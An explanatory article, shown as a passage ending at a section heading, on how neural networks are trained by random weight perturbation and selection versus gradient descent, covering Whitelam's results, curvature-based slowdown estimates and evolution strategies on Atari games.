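# How neural networks are trained by selecting among random weight changes, and why their behaviour is hard to read from the weights

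## Programs, weights and training

A neural network is a computing system made of many simple units and the connections between them. Each connection has an adjustable number, its weight, and the weights and wiring together determine what the network computes. A training program sets the weights. It starts from random values, tries the network on examples and changes the weights in ways that improve the results. One way to do this resembles breeding. The program copies the network, changes the copies' weights at random, keeps the copy that does best and repeats the process. Researchers call this neuroevolution, a term that *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) also applies to methods that evolve the wiring. The program can instead calculate which small change to each weight would help, and make that change. Nearly all large models of 2026 are trained this way. Both methods produce a long list of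 numbers, and it is hard to tell from the list what the network does, let alone what it pursues, if anything.

A popular account of the breeding version is *How Machines Learn*, a YouTube video by CGP Grey. Boing Boing's *CGP Grey explains how machines learn* (2017) recommended it that December, along with a short "footnote" video. A viewer's transcript of the main video appears as STEM GENE's *How machines Learn*. Grey imagines someone who wants a program that can tell a photo of a bee from a photo of a three, which people can do at a glance but cannot write down how to do. The person writes two simpler programs. One builds candidate "bots" by connecting parts almost at random, and the other tests them on a pile of photos and grades them against an answer key. The builder then makes changed copies and new combinations of the best candidates, and the rest are discarded. Grey explains that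 this works because there are thousands of candidates, a million test questions and as many rounds as needed, even though "a builder that builds at random, and a teacher that doesn't teach" ought not to get anywhere. Eventually one candidate sorts new photos fairly well, but nobody can explain how it does so, including the person who set up the process.

Grey qualified this at once in a footnote video, which VoiceTube has transcribed. He calls his story a "genetic breeding model", an older technique that he chose because it is simpler to show. The leading systems of 2017 instead trained a single student with a great many dials, each setting the strength of one connection. A program calculated how to turn every dial to bring the student closer to the right answer. Grey suspected that breeding would come back once computing power had grown enough. He also remarked that the student with the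 dials still has some of the problems of the bred one, but he didn't name them. If opacity is one of these problems, and a network with calculated weights is as hard to read as one produced by selecting random changes, then the randomness is not what makes the weights hard to read.

### A thermostat in one line and in two numbers

Suppose a programmer writes a control program for a thermostat that contains the line "if temperature is below 18, heat". A reader can see the program's aim from this line and can tell which number to change to make the target 19 degrees instead.

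A single artificial neuron can do the same job. A neuron takes in one or more numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds a further adjustable number (the offset, which people usually count among the weights) and passes the sum through some simple fixed function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The thermostat neuron has one input, the temperature T in degrees Celsius. Suppose training gave it the weight −2.3 and the offset 41.4, and the heater runs whenever the sum −2.3T + 41.4 is above zero. At 17 degrees the sum is 2.3, so the heater runs. At 20 degrees it is −4.6, so the heater is off. The sum is zero at 41.4 / 2.3 = 18 degrees. The numbers the network computes for a particular input, such as the sums 2.3 and −4.6, are called activations. They change with the temperature, while the weights stay fixed after training.

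So a single division can show what one neuron does, but the reader also has to know that the input is in Celsius and that a positive sum means "heat". If the input were in Fahrenheit, the same pair of numbers would shut the heater off at about 8°C below freezing. Neither number alone determines the switching point. The pairs (−1, 18) and (−4.6, 82.8), for example, switch the heater at exactly the same temperature.

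Neurons are arranged in layers. Those in one layer work in parallel on the same inputs, and their outputs are the inputs to the next layer. From the second layer on, the quantities that a neuron combines have no names. If a second-layer neuron takes in the outputs of fifty others, one can still work out where its sum crosses zero, but the answer is a condition on fifty quantities, each a mixture of the original inputs. In the third layer, the quantities are mixtures of those mixtures. A weight near the input can affect every output of the network, so it has no separate function that one could look up. There are also far more ways to change the weights without changing the behaviour than there were with the thermostat's two numbers. Ten neurons in a layer can be put in 3,628,800 different orders, and the network computes exactly the same thing as long as their connections move with them.

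Every number in the network is visible, and anyone with enough patience can redo the arithmetic, but there is no longer a way to get from that arithmetic to a description such as "heats below 18". Grey similarly grants, in the STEM GENE transcript, that one can understand a single part and vaguely grasp the purpose of a cluster. He also says that what such a bot is "thinking" is not really knowable, which is a stronger claim than the arithmetic supports. The arithmetic shows that the weights come without a description. Whether someone could work one out remains open, and the field of interpretability tries to do so.

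A network trained in course notes from the University of Delaware has 31 weights. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.6 billion, and its current successors have hundreds of billions.

Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay "Software 2.0" is the classic statement of the contrast between the line and the two numbers. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and led Tesla's work on AI at the time. In Software 1.0, a person writes the instructions, as in the thermostat line. In Software 2.0, a person writes down an objective, and a search finds a network that does well by it. In a November 2025 passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, Karpathy argued that people can now obtain programs they could never hope to write by hand, because they need only specify an objective, such as classification accuracy or a reward, and then search "the program space via gradient descent". The publisher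 O'Reilly quotes his shorter version, that Software 1.0 easily automates what people can specify and Software 2.0 easily automates what they can verify. Karpathy counts a task as verifiable if one can start it afresh, attempt it many times with little effort and reward the attempts automatically. Telling bees from threes suits Software 2.0, since no one can specify the difference but anyone can mark the answers.

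The formula does not cover behaviour that nobody verifies. Grey's imaginary bot, for example, does well on photos like those in its test but is useless on videos and fails on upside-down photos. Karpathy's contrast does not really depend on gradient descent, since breeding searches the same space of possible networks for the same objective, though less efficiently.

### Copy, perturb, score, select

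Either kind of search needs a score, a number that measures how well a network is doing. The score is called a loss if the goal is to make it small and a reward if the goal is to make it large. The University of Delaware notes introduce the loss as the answer to "how wrong is the network?" and use the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the predictions and the right answers.

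With a score in hand, the breeding method is a loop of four steps.

1. Copy the current network, the parent, several times.
2. Perturb the copies, that is, add a small random number to each of their weights. They are now the offspring, and together they form the population of this round.
3. Score every offspring on the same test.
4. Select the best one, make it the new parent and go back to the first step.

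Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, studies roughly the simplest version of this, in which the parent also competes and stays in place if all its offspring do worse. A method that keeps the best and discards the rest is a genetic algorithm. There are many variants. For instance, Grey's builder recombines several survivors, and methods now called evolution strategies move the parent by an average of all the perturbations, with more weight on those that scored well.

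The thermostat can illustrate the loop. Suppose someone who wants the room at 18 degrees marks the right answers for five temperatures: heat at 5, 12 and 17 degrees, off at 22 and 25. The loss is the number of mistakes. The first parent has a weight of −1 and an offset of 10, so it switches at 10 degrees. It wrongly leaves the heater off at 12 and 17, so its loss is 2. Random changes produce three offspring. One has a weight of −1.1 and an offset of 9.9 and switches at 9 degrees; another has −1.2 and 9.6 and switches at 8. Both still make two mistakes. The third has −0.9 and 11.7 and switches at 13. It makes only one mistake, so it becomes the parent. In the next round, an offspring with −0.7 and 14 switches at 20 degrees and gets all five readings right.

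The program made random changes to the weights and compared the results, without ever calculating which direction the weights should move. Whitelam proves that if the changes are small enough, this procedure moves the weights, on average, in the direction that gradient descent calculates.

### Calculating the change

Gradient descent works without the copies. As Karpathy explains in *microgpt*, the training program calculates whether nudging each weight up a little would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. These values, one per weight, make up the gradient. The program then shifts all the weights at once by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next example.

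Gradient descent needs a loss that responds to tiny changes in the weights, and the number of mistakes usually doesn't. If the thermostat's weight changes from −1 to −0.999, it still makes two mistakes, so the answer to Karpathy's question is zero. A suitable loss can be made by turning the neuron's sum z into a probability of heating, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and taking the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. At 12 degrees the parent from the last example has z = −2, so it gives "heat" a probability of 0.12, and its loss is 2.13. The gradient of this loss is p − 1 for the offset, about −0.88, and the same number times the temperature for the weight, about −10.6. Both are negative, so raising the weight and the offset slightly lowers the loss. One step of a hundredth of the gradient, calculated from this one example without any guessing, takes the weight to −0.894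 and the offset to 10.009. The probability of heating at 12 degrees rises to 0.33, the loss falls to 1.12, and the switching point moves from 10 degrees to 11.2.

In a network with many layers, a weight near the input affects the loss only through the neurons that come after it. Backpropagation keeps track of these effects using the chain rule of calculus. Karpathy illustrates the rule with an example in which a car goes twice as fast as a bicycle and the bicycle goes four times as fast as a man on foot, so the car goes eight times as fast as the man. Rates of change along a path through the network multiply in the same way, and where a number influences the loss along several paths, the contributions add up. Backpropagation starts at the loss and works backwards, reusing the products it has already computed, so a single backward pass yields the gradient for every weight. That pass takes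 about as much computation as scoring a few randomly changed copies of the network, and each scoring gives only one number, however many weights the copy has.

The University of Houston's *Backpropagation*, a script from its radio series on machines, calls the procedure "the trick behind modern AI", and Karpathy's guide supports that description. His *microgpt*, published in February 2026, is a single 200-line file that trains a very small language model of the same type as ChatGPT. It uses backpropagation and Adam, a refinement of gradient descent that keeps running averages of recent gradients for each weight. He maintains that the core algorithm would be the same for a commercial model, which would have hundreds of billions of weights instead of 4,192 and would train on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) instead of 32,000 first names, using thousands of processors for months.

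This long first training on broad data is called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune the model, which is a shorter training towards particular behaviour. When they fine-tune on selected conversations, they use the same algorithm on different documents. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model produces answers and people, another model or an automatic check assign rewards to them. Developers normally use these rewards to take another gradient step on the same model, rather than to select among randomly altered copies as in Grey's school for bots.

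Whitelam sees no need for genetic algorithms where gradient methods work well. He recommends them where the gradient is unreliable or unavailable, for example in a laboratory experiment that adjusts a physical apparatus, where the chain rule can't be applied. A count of mistakes is a simpler example, because it has no useful gradient either.

### Three things called "the code"

The "code" of a neural network can mean the program that trains it, the program that runs it, or its weights, and a reader can learn very different amounts from each. Karpathy's *microgpt* is a convenient example because both programs are in one 200-line file and it has only a few thousand weights.

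The training program contains the training objective, which in *microgpt* is one line, `loss_t = -probs[target_id].log()`. The network has to predict the next letter of a name, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct letter. A network that guesses evenly among the 27 possibilities (26 letters and a marker for the end of the name) has a loss of about 3.3. After a thousand steps the loss is around 2.37, roughly what a network would get by guessing evenly among eleven. Someone who reads the program can learn exactly what training rewarded, but not what the network learned. Karpathy mentions some regularities that the trained network reflects, for instance that names often begin with a consonant, that "q" and "u" tend to go together and that three consonants in a row are rare. None of these is in the program. Reading the program also doesn't reveal whether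 a network trained this way pursues what the loss measured. What a network pursues, if it pursues anything stable, is its learned objective, which can differ from the training objective.

The program that runs the network is shorter still. In *microgpt* it is a function of about 35 lines, plus a few helper functions and a loop that picks one letter after another. The code shows how the network is wired. A reader can see that earlier letters can influence the choice of the next in only one place, and that the network never uses more than 16 characters. But the function is identical before and after training, and Karpathy points out that one could replace the names with a list of cities or Pokémon without changing the rest of the code. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and nothing computes the loss. The thermostat program runs the line containing its aim at every temperature reading,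 but the running network has no such line.

The weights in *microgpt* are 4,192 numbers that start as small random values and change over a thousand steps of training. Only these changes make the program produce "kamon", "karai" and "alela" instead of jumbled letters. Everything the network has learned about names is in the weights, and together with the wiring they determine every output it can give. But a person who opens the file can learn almost nothing from them, for the reasons that first applied at the second layer of neurons.

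Someone can therefore have complete access to a model, meaning its weights and the program that runs it, and still have no written description of what it does. If they also have the training program, they can see what the model's makers scored.

### What the score leaves out

The line that computes the loss uses only one number from the network, an entry in `probs`, the list of output probabilities. It does not use the activations that led to that output. Two networks that give the same outputs therefore get exactly the same loss, even if one is neatly arranged inside and the other is a tangle, so selection among random copies cannot favour the neat one.

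Gradient descent does not favour networks that people can easily follow either. Backpropagation calculates a gradient for every weight, but the gradient measures only how much that weight contributed to the error at the output. If changing a weight would make the network easier to follow but leave the output the same, its gradient is zero. Developers sometimes add a term that depends directly on the weights. Weight decay, which Karpathy lists among the settings that need tuning in large models, pulls all weights towards zero. However, a network with small weights is not necessarily easier to follow, and someone would have to express ease of following as a number before training could reward it. Karpathy's loss has no such term.

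Training neither rewards nor penalises readability. The thermostat neuron is readable because it is so small, though nothing rewarded it for that. A larger network could also end up with an orderly structure if that happened to be a good way to get the outputs right. But training does not favour order for its own sake, whether the weights change by chance and selection or by calculation. The score therefore does not distinguish between Grey's two students.

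A network can also score perfectly without doing what its trainer wanted. The thermostat neuron from the breeding example, with a weight of −0.7 and an offset of 14, answered all five test questions correctly. It switches at 20 degrees, but the person who marked the answers wanted 18. Any switching point between 17 and 22 earns a perfect score on those five readings, so further search could not improve the score. Gradient descent on the smoother loss would not find 18 either; with these readings it drifts towards 19.5, halfway between 17 and 22. With one neuron, dividing 14 by 0.7 gives the switching point and exposes the mistake. In a network with thousands of neurons, nobody knows which calculation would expose it, and the owner finds out only when the room is at 19 degrees and the heating is on.

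## A network of 241 weights learns a sine curve

Whitelam proved that selection among random changes follows the gradient on average. He tested the proof by running the same training algorithm on two cases. One has only two adjustable numbers, so a reader can check a round of training with a calculator. The other is a neural network with 241 weights that learns part of a sine curve.

### One round by hand

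In each round, the program makes M copies of the parent network, called offspring, and adds a separate random change to every weight in each one. It draws these changes from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so σ sets their typical size. It then computes the loss of each offspring, and the best one replaces the parent if its loss is no higher than the parent's. With M = 1, the program tries only one offspring per round, which is known as hill climbing.

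In the two-number case, the weights are x and y and the loss is x² + 3y². Its graph is a bowl with its lowest point at (0, 0), curving three times as sharply in the y direction as in the x direction. Suppose the parent is at (1, 1), where the loss is 4, and has three offspring.

| Offspring | Position | Change in x | Change in y | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 1.05) | −0.10 | +0.05 | 4.12 |
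| B | (1.05, 0.9) | +0.05 | −0.10 | 3.53 |
| C | (0.9, 1) | −0.10 | 0 | 3.81 |

B has the lowest loss and becomes the parent. The gradient at (1, 1) is 2 for x and 6 for y, so the steepest way down lowers y three times as fast as x. B's step is 45 degrees away from that direction. It lowers y but raises x, which moves x further from the bottom of the bowl, and the improvement in y outweighs the harm from x. C moves x the right way, but the algorithm keeps or discards whole copies, so it cannot combine C's x with B's y. A step of the same length straight downhill would reach (0.965, 0.894), where the loss is 3.33. B reduces the loss by 0.47, compared with 0.67 for that step.

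Whitelam ran this case ten thousand times from (1, 1), with five offspring per round and much smaller changes (σ = 0.005). Single runs wobble around gradient descent's path to the bottom, and the average of all the runs closely matches that path.

### The sine network

The neural network has one input, four layers of eight neurons each, and one output. It has 241 weights, counting the offsets. Each neuron in the four layers passes its sum through tanh, a smooth function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The program scores the network at ten equally spaced inputs between 0 and 1, where the right answer is sin(πx). Over this range the sine rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the network has to learn a single hump. The program doesn't specify how the weights should combine to produce the hump, and it doesn't score the network between the ten points.

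Whitelam trained the network 480 times, again with five offspring per round, and averaged the losses of all the runs at each stage of training. He compared this average with normalised gradient descent, in which every step has the same length however steep the slope. The average loss follows the gradient-descent curve until the gradient has shrunk to roughly σ times the largest curvature of the loss, and then diverges from it. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes along a given direction.

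He did this with σ = 0.001 and with σ = 0.0001. By the condition just given, the match should hold with the smaller changes until the gradient is about ten times smaller, but they take ten times as many rounds to cover the same distance.

The 480 runs were enough because he averaged losses. Averaging the weights themselves to a fixed accuracy takes more runs when the network has more weights.

### Why the best copy moves downhill

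At any moment in training, the gradient points in the steepest uphill direction in the space of the 241 weights. Any perturbation is the sum of a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it, just as a walker's movement on a hillside is partly up or down the slope and partly along the contour line.

Call the part along the gradient σu. Since the program draws all 241 random numbers independently from the same bell curve, u follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whichever way the gradient happens to point. It is also independent of the part across. If the perturbation is small, the loss changes by

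change in loss ≈ σ × |gradient| × u,

where |gradient| is the length of the gradient, that is, the steepness of the slope. The part across does not appear in the formula, because walking along a contour line does not change one's height. What the formula omits is of the order of σ². For offspring B, multiplying each change by its slope gives 2 × 0.05 + 6 × (−0.1) = −0.5, and the true change was −0.47. The difference comes from the curvature of the bowl.

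To this approximation, the offspring with the lowest loss is simply the one with the most negative u. Each u is negative half the time, so all M offspring are worse than the parent with probability 1 in 2^M, which for five offspring is one round in 32. In the other 31 the parent moves downhill. It also moves sideways, because the winner brings along whatever changes it happened to have in the other 240 directions. Those changes had no influence on which offspring won, so they are as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and over many runs they average out to zero. That leaves

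average change of the weights = −c × σ × gradient / |gradient|.

This is a step of normalised gradient descent with length cσ, though the program has never calculated a gradient.

A single step is very different from this average. With 241 weights, the sideways part of a perturbation is about 15.5σ long, while the winner among five offspring moves about 1.2σ downhill, so the parent moves at about 86 degrees to the steepest downhill direction. Training still makes progress because the downhill parts of successive steps add up while the sideways parts mostly cancel. If the slope kept the same direction, the total downhill movement would exceed the net sideways movement after about 175 rounds.

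The step coefficient c depends only on the number of offspring, M. It is the average of the largest of M draws from the standard bell curve, counting the largest as zero when it is negative. For one offspring, c is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. For five it is about 1.17, for a hundred about 2.5, and for very large populations it approaches √(2 ln M), which grows extremely slowly. Five offspring therefore make about 2.9 times as much progress per round as one, but require five times as much scoring. A hundred make about 6.3 times as much progress and require a hundred times as much scoring. On a single processor, trying one offspring at a time is most efficient. Large populations are worthwhile when many processors can score offspring at once.

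The average step length does not depend on how steep the slope is, because selection uses only the ranking of the scores. Multiplying every loss by a thousand would not change which offspring win. Whitelam showed that the ranking alone is enough to find the downhill direction. Ordinary gradient descent takes longer steps on steeper slopes, and evolution strategies that average all the perturbations, weighted by score, are designed to estimate the gradient itself.

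### One copy, accepted or rejected by chance

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) gave an earlier version of the result that needs no population. In each round, the method compares a parent with one changed copy. The copy replaces the parent if its loss is no higher. If its loss is higher by an amount d, it replaces the parent with probability e^(−βd), where β is a number the experimenter fixes in advance. Physicists have used this rule, the Metropolis algorithm, since the 1950s to simulate molecules. One of the paper's tests used β = 1000. At that value, a copy whose loss is 0.001 higher replaces the parent about 37% of the time, and a copy whose loss is 0.01 higher almost never does.

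For small changes, the weights again follow gradient descent plus random noise, but this time it is ordinary gradient descent, with an average step of βσ²/2 times the gradient. The chance of accepting a worse copy depends on how much worse it is, so a steeper slope gives a longer average step, which does not happen when copies are only ranked. If β is infinite, the program never accepts a worse copy, so the method becomes hill climbing and its average step has a fixed length of 0.40σ.

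Whitelam and colleagues checked this on networks that learned sine curves. For a network with 90 weights, they averaged a thousand hill-climbing runs from the same starting weights. The average was close to the gradient-descent result, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. For a deeper network, with 7,489 weights in eight layers of 32 neurons, the average of a hundred runs essentially matched the gradient-descent result weight by weight. They conclude that the two methods also converge in the same way and produce networks that generalise equally well to new inputs.

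That conclusion is safest for the average, or for a run with very small changes. People normally train a network once and use the result, and the weights of single runs were scattered on either side of the gradient-descent values. In the test with β = 1000, single runs bore little resemblance to gradient descent, although the average of a thousand still followed it. The agreement of the averages still bears on why weights are hard to read. If averaging many randomly changed networks produces the same network as a calculated gradient would, the drift of training is the same in both methods, and randomness only adds scatter around it.

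### What the sideways movement costs

A sideways step leaves the loss unchanged only to a first approximation. Someone who stands on the inside of a bowl and steps in a straight line along the contour ends up slightly higher, because the wall curves upwards, and how much higher depends on the curvature. The bowl x² + 3y² has a curvature of 2 in the x direction and 6 in the y direction. A loss that depends on N weights has N such curvatures, along N perpendicular directions. These curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. A random perturbation moves the weights along all N directions, so every curvature affects how much the loss rises.

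For hill climbing with one offspring, Whitelam estimates the average change in the loss per round as

−0.40 × σ × |gradient| + ¼ × σ² × (sum of the curvatures).

Larger perturbations bring a larger gain, but the cost grows with the square of σ, so there is a best size in between. At that size the loss falls on average by |gradient|² / (2π × sum of the curvatures) per round. Gradient descent does not take these sideways steps. Its step only has to be short enough not to overshoot in the most sharply curved direction, and it lowers the loss by roughly |gradient|² / (largest curvature). Dividing one rate by the other gives

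slowdown ≈ 2π × (sum of the curvatures) / (largest curvature).

On the two-number bowl this is 2π × 8/6, or about 8.4. The formula somewhat overstates the advantage of gradient descent, because it ignores the curvature along the gradient step, which can reduce the gain by up to half. A step of one sixth of the gradient moves the parent from (1, 1) to (0.67, 0) and lowers the loss by 3.56. Hill climbing at its best perturbation size lowers the loss by an estimated 0.80 per trial, so the ratio at this point is about 4.5.

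The ratio of the sum of the curvatures to the largest one is called the effective rank, and it can be very different from the number of weights. If a million directions all curve equally, the effective rank is a million, and hill climbing is about 6.3 million times slower than gradient descent. Evolutionary theorists had an exact result for this case, N/0.2025, which gives 4.9 million. Slowdowns of this size are the basis of the common opinion that random search is hopeless for large networks. But if the curvatures fall off as k to the power −1.3, the second largest is 41% of the largest, the tenth is 5%, and the thousandth is about 0.01%. The sum of all million is then only 3.9 times the largest, so the slowdown is about 24, and adding more weights would never raise it above 25.

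The table gives the formula's results for several rates of decline. Whitelam cites exponents between about 0.8 and 1.3 for neural networks.

| Curvatures fall as k to the power | Slowdown, a million weights | Slowdown, a billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all equal) | 6.3 million | 6.3 billion |
| −0.8 | about 470 | about 1,950 |
| −1 | about 90 | about 134 |
| −1.3 | about 24 | about 25 |

He also measured the slowdown in simulations with equal curvatures and with the exponent −1.3, and it followed the formula as the number of dimensions grew by a factor of 100,000. But the simulated losses were bowls of constant shape with only positive curvatures, as the derivation assumes. In real networks, the curvatures change as the weights move, and the loss can curve downwards in some directions. Whitelam therefore offers the slowdown as a plausible scaling argument and does not claim to have proved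 it for neural networks.

The estimate also depends on how well the power law describes real curvatures. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2022), one of the two sources for the exponents, measured the curvatures of LeNet, a small image classifier, on four image datasets. After training, the curvatures fell as a power law with exponents between 1.01 and 1.10. Before training, when the weights were still random, the curvatures did not follow a power law, so the estimate may not apply to the start of training.

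Xie and colleagues also ran their statistical tests mainly on the thousand or so largest curvatures, since estimating the many tiny ones takes a lot of computation and gives very inaccurate results. The tiny ones matter here because, with a million weights and an exponent of 1, the thousand largest curvatures account for only about half of the sum. A single exponent is also unlikely to fit every network, since *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2026) reports that a related exponent varies with layer type, architecture and task.

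### Measured against backpropagation

The slowdown is a ratio of step counts, but a step of hill climbing takes less computation than a step of gradient descent. A trial in hill climbing takes one forward pass, in which the program runs the network on the training examples. A step of gradient descent takes a forward and a backward pass. If the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, a common rule of thumb, a slowdown of 25 in steps is a slowdown of about 8 in computation.

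*Training neural networks using Metropolis Monte Carlo and an adaptive variant* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2022) compares hill climbing with plain gradient descent on a network of 13,002 weights that recognises handwritten digits. Each method ran for 100,000 steps. At the best settings, hill climbing reached about 95% accuracy on new digits and gradient descent about 96%. Gradient descent improved faster at first and tolerated a wider range of step sizes. Whitelam and colleagues point out that someone who tried only one badly chosen σ could have concluded that hill climbing does not work at all. On a network of 11 million weights, an adaptive version of hill climbing reached about the same accuracy as gradient descent but took longer.

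If a random change to a network's weights is small enough, it has about a one in two chance of reducing the loss, however many weights there are. The chance would shrink exponentially with the number of weights if each weight had to change for the better, but only the total effect on the loss matters. Whitelam and colleagues measured how often the program accepted changes of a fixed typical size while networks of different sizes learned a sine curve. At the same loss, the acceptance rate fell only about tenfold as the number of weights rose from about a hundred to about a million. It fell much more sharply as the loss became small.

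Uneven networks were harder to train than large ones. When some neurons have many more incoming connections or much larger outputs than others, any single σ pushes some neurons to the limits of their range while barely changing others. Plain hill climbing then stops making progress. The paper's remedy was to scale the perturbation separately for each weight.

The more recent *Beyond Backpropagation* (Zhao, 2026) changed one weight at a time and kept the change if the loss did not rise. By the same first-order argument, each weight drifts in its own downhill direction at the same average speed, whether its slope is steep or gentle, so the network moves downhill by a different path from gradient descent. A five-layer network with about 335,000 weights took about 2.5 hours to learn the digits, against 23 minutes with backpropagation, and reached practically the same accuracy (98.3% against 98.2%).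 Both methods used all 60,000 training images at every step. Gradient descent usually trains faster on small batches of examples, so the gap in training time is probably wider in practice. A small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, took about 48 hours to train on the same digits.

Zhao reports that in a 21-layer network with 1.4 million weights, the program accepted fewer than half as many changes as there were weights. More than half of the weights must therefore have kept their random starting values, yet the network recognised about 97% of new digits. Anyone trying to read the weights would be looking mostly at numbers that training never altered. These numbers still affect the output, because the accepted changes improved the loss only in combination with them.

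### Large perturbations and flat stretches

The program's moves match gradient descent only when the gradient is much larger than σ times the largest curvature. On the two-number bowl with σ = 0.1, that product is 0.6. At (1, 1) the gradient's length is 6.3, so the condition holds. At (0.1, 0.1) its length is only 0.63, so the condition fails. The parent's loss there is 0.04, but its offspring average 0.08 because the bowl's upward curvature adds an average of 0.04 when perturbations are this large. The program can still occasionally find an improvement, but its moves no longer resemble gradient descent. In their 2020 experiments, Whitelam and colleagues found an intermediate range of larger perturbations in which networks still learned, though by a different path. With even larger perturbations, the networks stopped learning.

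The argument also fails where the gradient is zero. The gradient then has no direction, so no part of a perturbation can be said to lie along it, and the change in loss depends on the terms that the first approximation left out. On a flat stretch, every copy scores the same as its parent. Because the program accepts ties, the weights change at random until they reach a slope, whereas gradient descent would not move. This can be an advantage. Whitelam and colleagues trained a network that reads an image one pixel at a time to tell zeros from ones. Gradient descent and Adam made no progress at any step size the researchers tried because the gradients were too small, but random changes brought the network to 99.8% accuracy.

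The thermostat trained by random changes and selection on five temperature readings is an extreme case of this, since its count of mistakes had no slope to follow. Whitelam's proof assumes a smooth loss, so it cannot explain why selection worked there. Selection worked because some random changes were large enough to move the switching point past the next reading.

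## Networks trained by mutation to play Atari games

### Evolved networks before 2017

Ingo Rechenberg, a German engineer, developed evolution strategies in the 1960s to improve technical designs. His early method was a form of hill climbing that tried one changed design per round. By the end of the 1980s, researchers were also evolving the weights of neural networks. An early example is David Montana and Lawrence Davis's 1989 paper "Training feedforward neural networks using genetic algorithms". *Direct evaluation of progression or regression of disease burden* (2022), a paper on neuroevolution and brain metastases, still cites it.

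NEAT, short for NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies, evolves a network's wiring as well as its weights. Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen developed it in 2002 at the University of Texas at Austin. Its first networks connect the inputs directly to the outputs. A mutation can change a weight, add a connection or insert a neuron into an existing connection, so the networks grow during training. NEAT also combines pairs of good networks, which is difficult because equivalent networks can have their neurons in different orders. For example, combining a parent whose neurons are ordered A, B, C with one ordered C, B, A can produce A, B, A, which lacks C. NEAT therefore numbers each new part when it first appears and matches the parents' parts by number. It also groups similar networks into species that compete mainly among themselves, which gives new wiring time to become useful.

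Evolved networks stayed small for a long time. In *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), Such, Madhavan and colleagues knew of no evolved robot controller with more than 1,560 weights, and they recalled that many people expected evolution to fail on networks with hundreds of thousands or millions. Their paper and one from OpenAI in the same year tested that expectation. Researchers now use evolution strategies on language models with billions of weights.

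### Evolution strategies on 1,440 processor cores

Both papers used games for the Atari 2600, an old home console. The network receives the pixels of the last few screen images and chooses a joystick action, and the game score is the reward. Backpropagation can calculate how the weights affect the choice of action, but not how the actions affect the score, because the training program has no formula for the game.

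Reinforcement learning methods deal with this in several ways. DQN, which DeepMind introduced, trains a network to predict how many points will follow from each action. Policy gradient methods, such as A3C, choose actions partly at random and then use backpropagation to make the choices that came before high scores more likely. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, put the randomness into the weights instead. Their program makes n perturbed copies of the parent, plays a whole game with each and then moves the parent:

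new weights = old weights + α × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ) / (nσ)

Here εᵢ is the list of random numbers for copy i, σ is the size of the perturbations, Fᵢ is the copy's score and α sets the length of the step.

In this example, the loss is the bowl x² + 3y², and the score is the negative of the loss. The parent is at (1, 1), and its four copies have simple changes instead of random ones.

| Change in x | Change in y | Score |
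|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | −4.84 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −3.24 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | −3.64 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | −4.44 |

With σ = 0.1, each ε is +1 or −1. The weighted sum for x is −4.84 + 3.24 − 3.64 + 4.44 = −0.8, and dividing by nσ = 0.4 gives −2. The same calculation for y gives −6. The gradient of the loss at (1, 1) is (2, 6), so the update points exactly downhill. With α = 0.02, the new parent is (0.96, 0.88), a point the program has never scored. A genetic algorithm would have kept the second copy, (0.9, 0.9), and moved x as far as y. Random perturbations give only a noisy estimate of the gradient, so real runs need many copies.

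Salimans and colleagues arranged their copies in opposite pairs, like those in the table, to reduce the noise. They also replaced the raw scores with ranks so that one copy with an extreme score could not dominate the step.

The update works well on many processors because of how computers produce random numbers. A random number generator starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. In the parallel set-up, every worker (a processor that plays games) has the parent's weights and all the other workers' seeds. Each round has three steps.

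1. Each worker generates its own perturbation, plays a game with the perturbed copy and sends the score to the others.
2. Each worker regenerates everyone else's perturbations from their seeds.
3. Each worker calculates the update, and all of them arrive at the same new parent.

Each worker sends one number per game, however large the network is, whereas workers in a policy gradient method have to exchange whole gradients, which contain one number for every weight. Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in about 11 hours on one machine with 18 cores, and in 10 minutes on 80 machines with 1,440 cores in total.

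"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" describes training networks to play 51 Atari games, each for a billion frames, which took about an hour per game on 720 cores. Evolution strategies scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28 than the published results for A3C, a policy gradient method, after a day of training. The two methods used about the same amount of computation, because evolution strategies used roughly three times as many frames but needed no backward pass. On simulated robots, evolution strategies needed up to about eight times as much experience as TRPO, another policy gradient method, to reach the same performance on the harder tasks, but less on most of the easier ones.

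Evolution strategies have an advantage in long games. A policy gradient method makes a random choice at every step, so the final score reflects thousands of them, and the noise in the estimated gradient grows with the length of the game. Evolution strategies make all their random choices before the game starts. But on some games, perturbed copies of a standard network tended to take the same action whatever was on the screen, and training worked reliably only after Salimans and colleagues rescaled the numbers inside the network.

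Some of the humanoids walked sideways or backwards, which never happened with TRPO. According to Such and colleagues, the task rewards standing and speed in a fixed direction, and penalises energy use and hard impacts. None of these terms depends on which way the body faces.

### A genetic algorithm with four million weights

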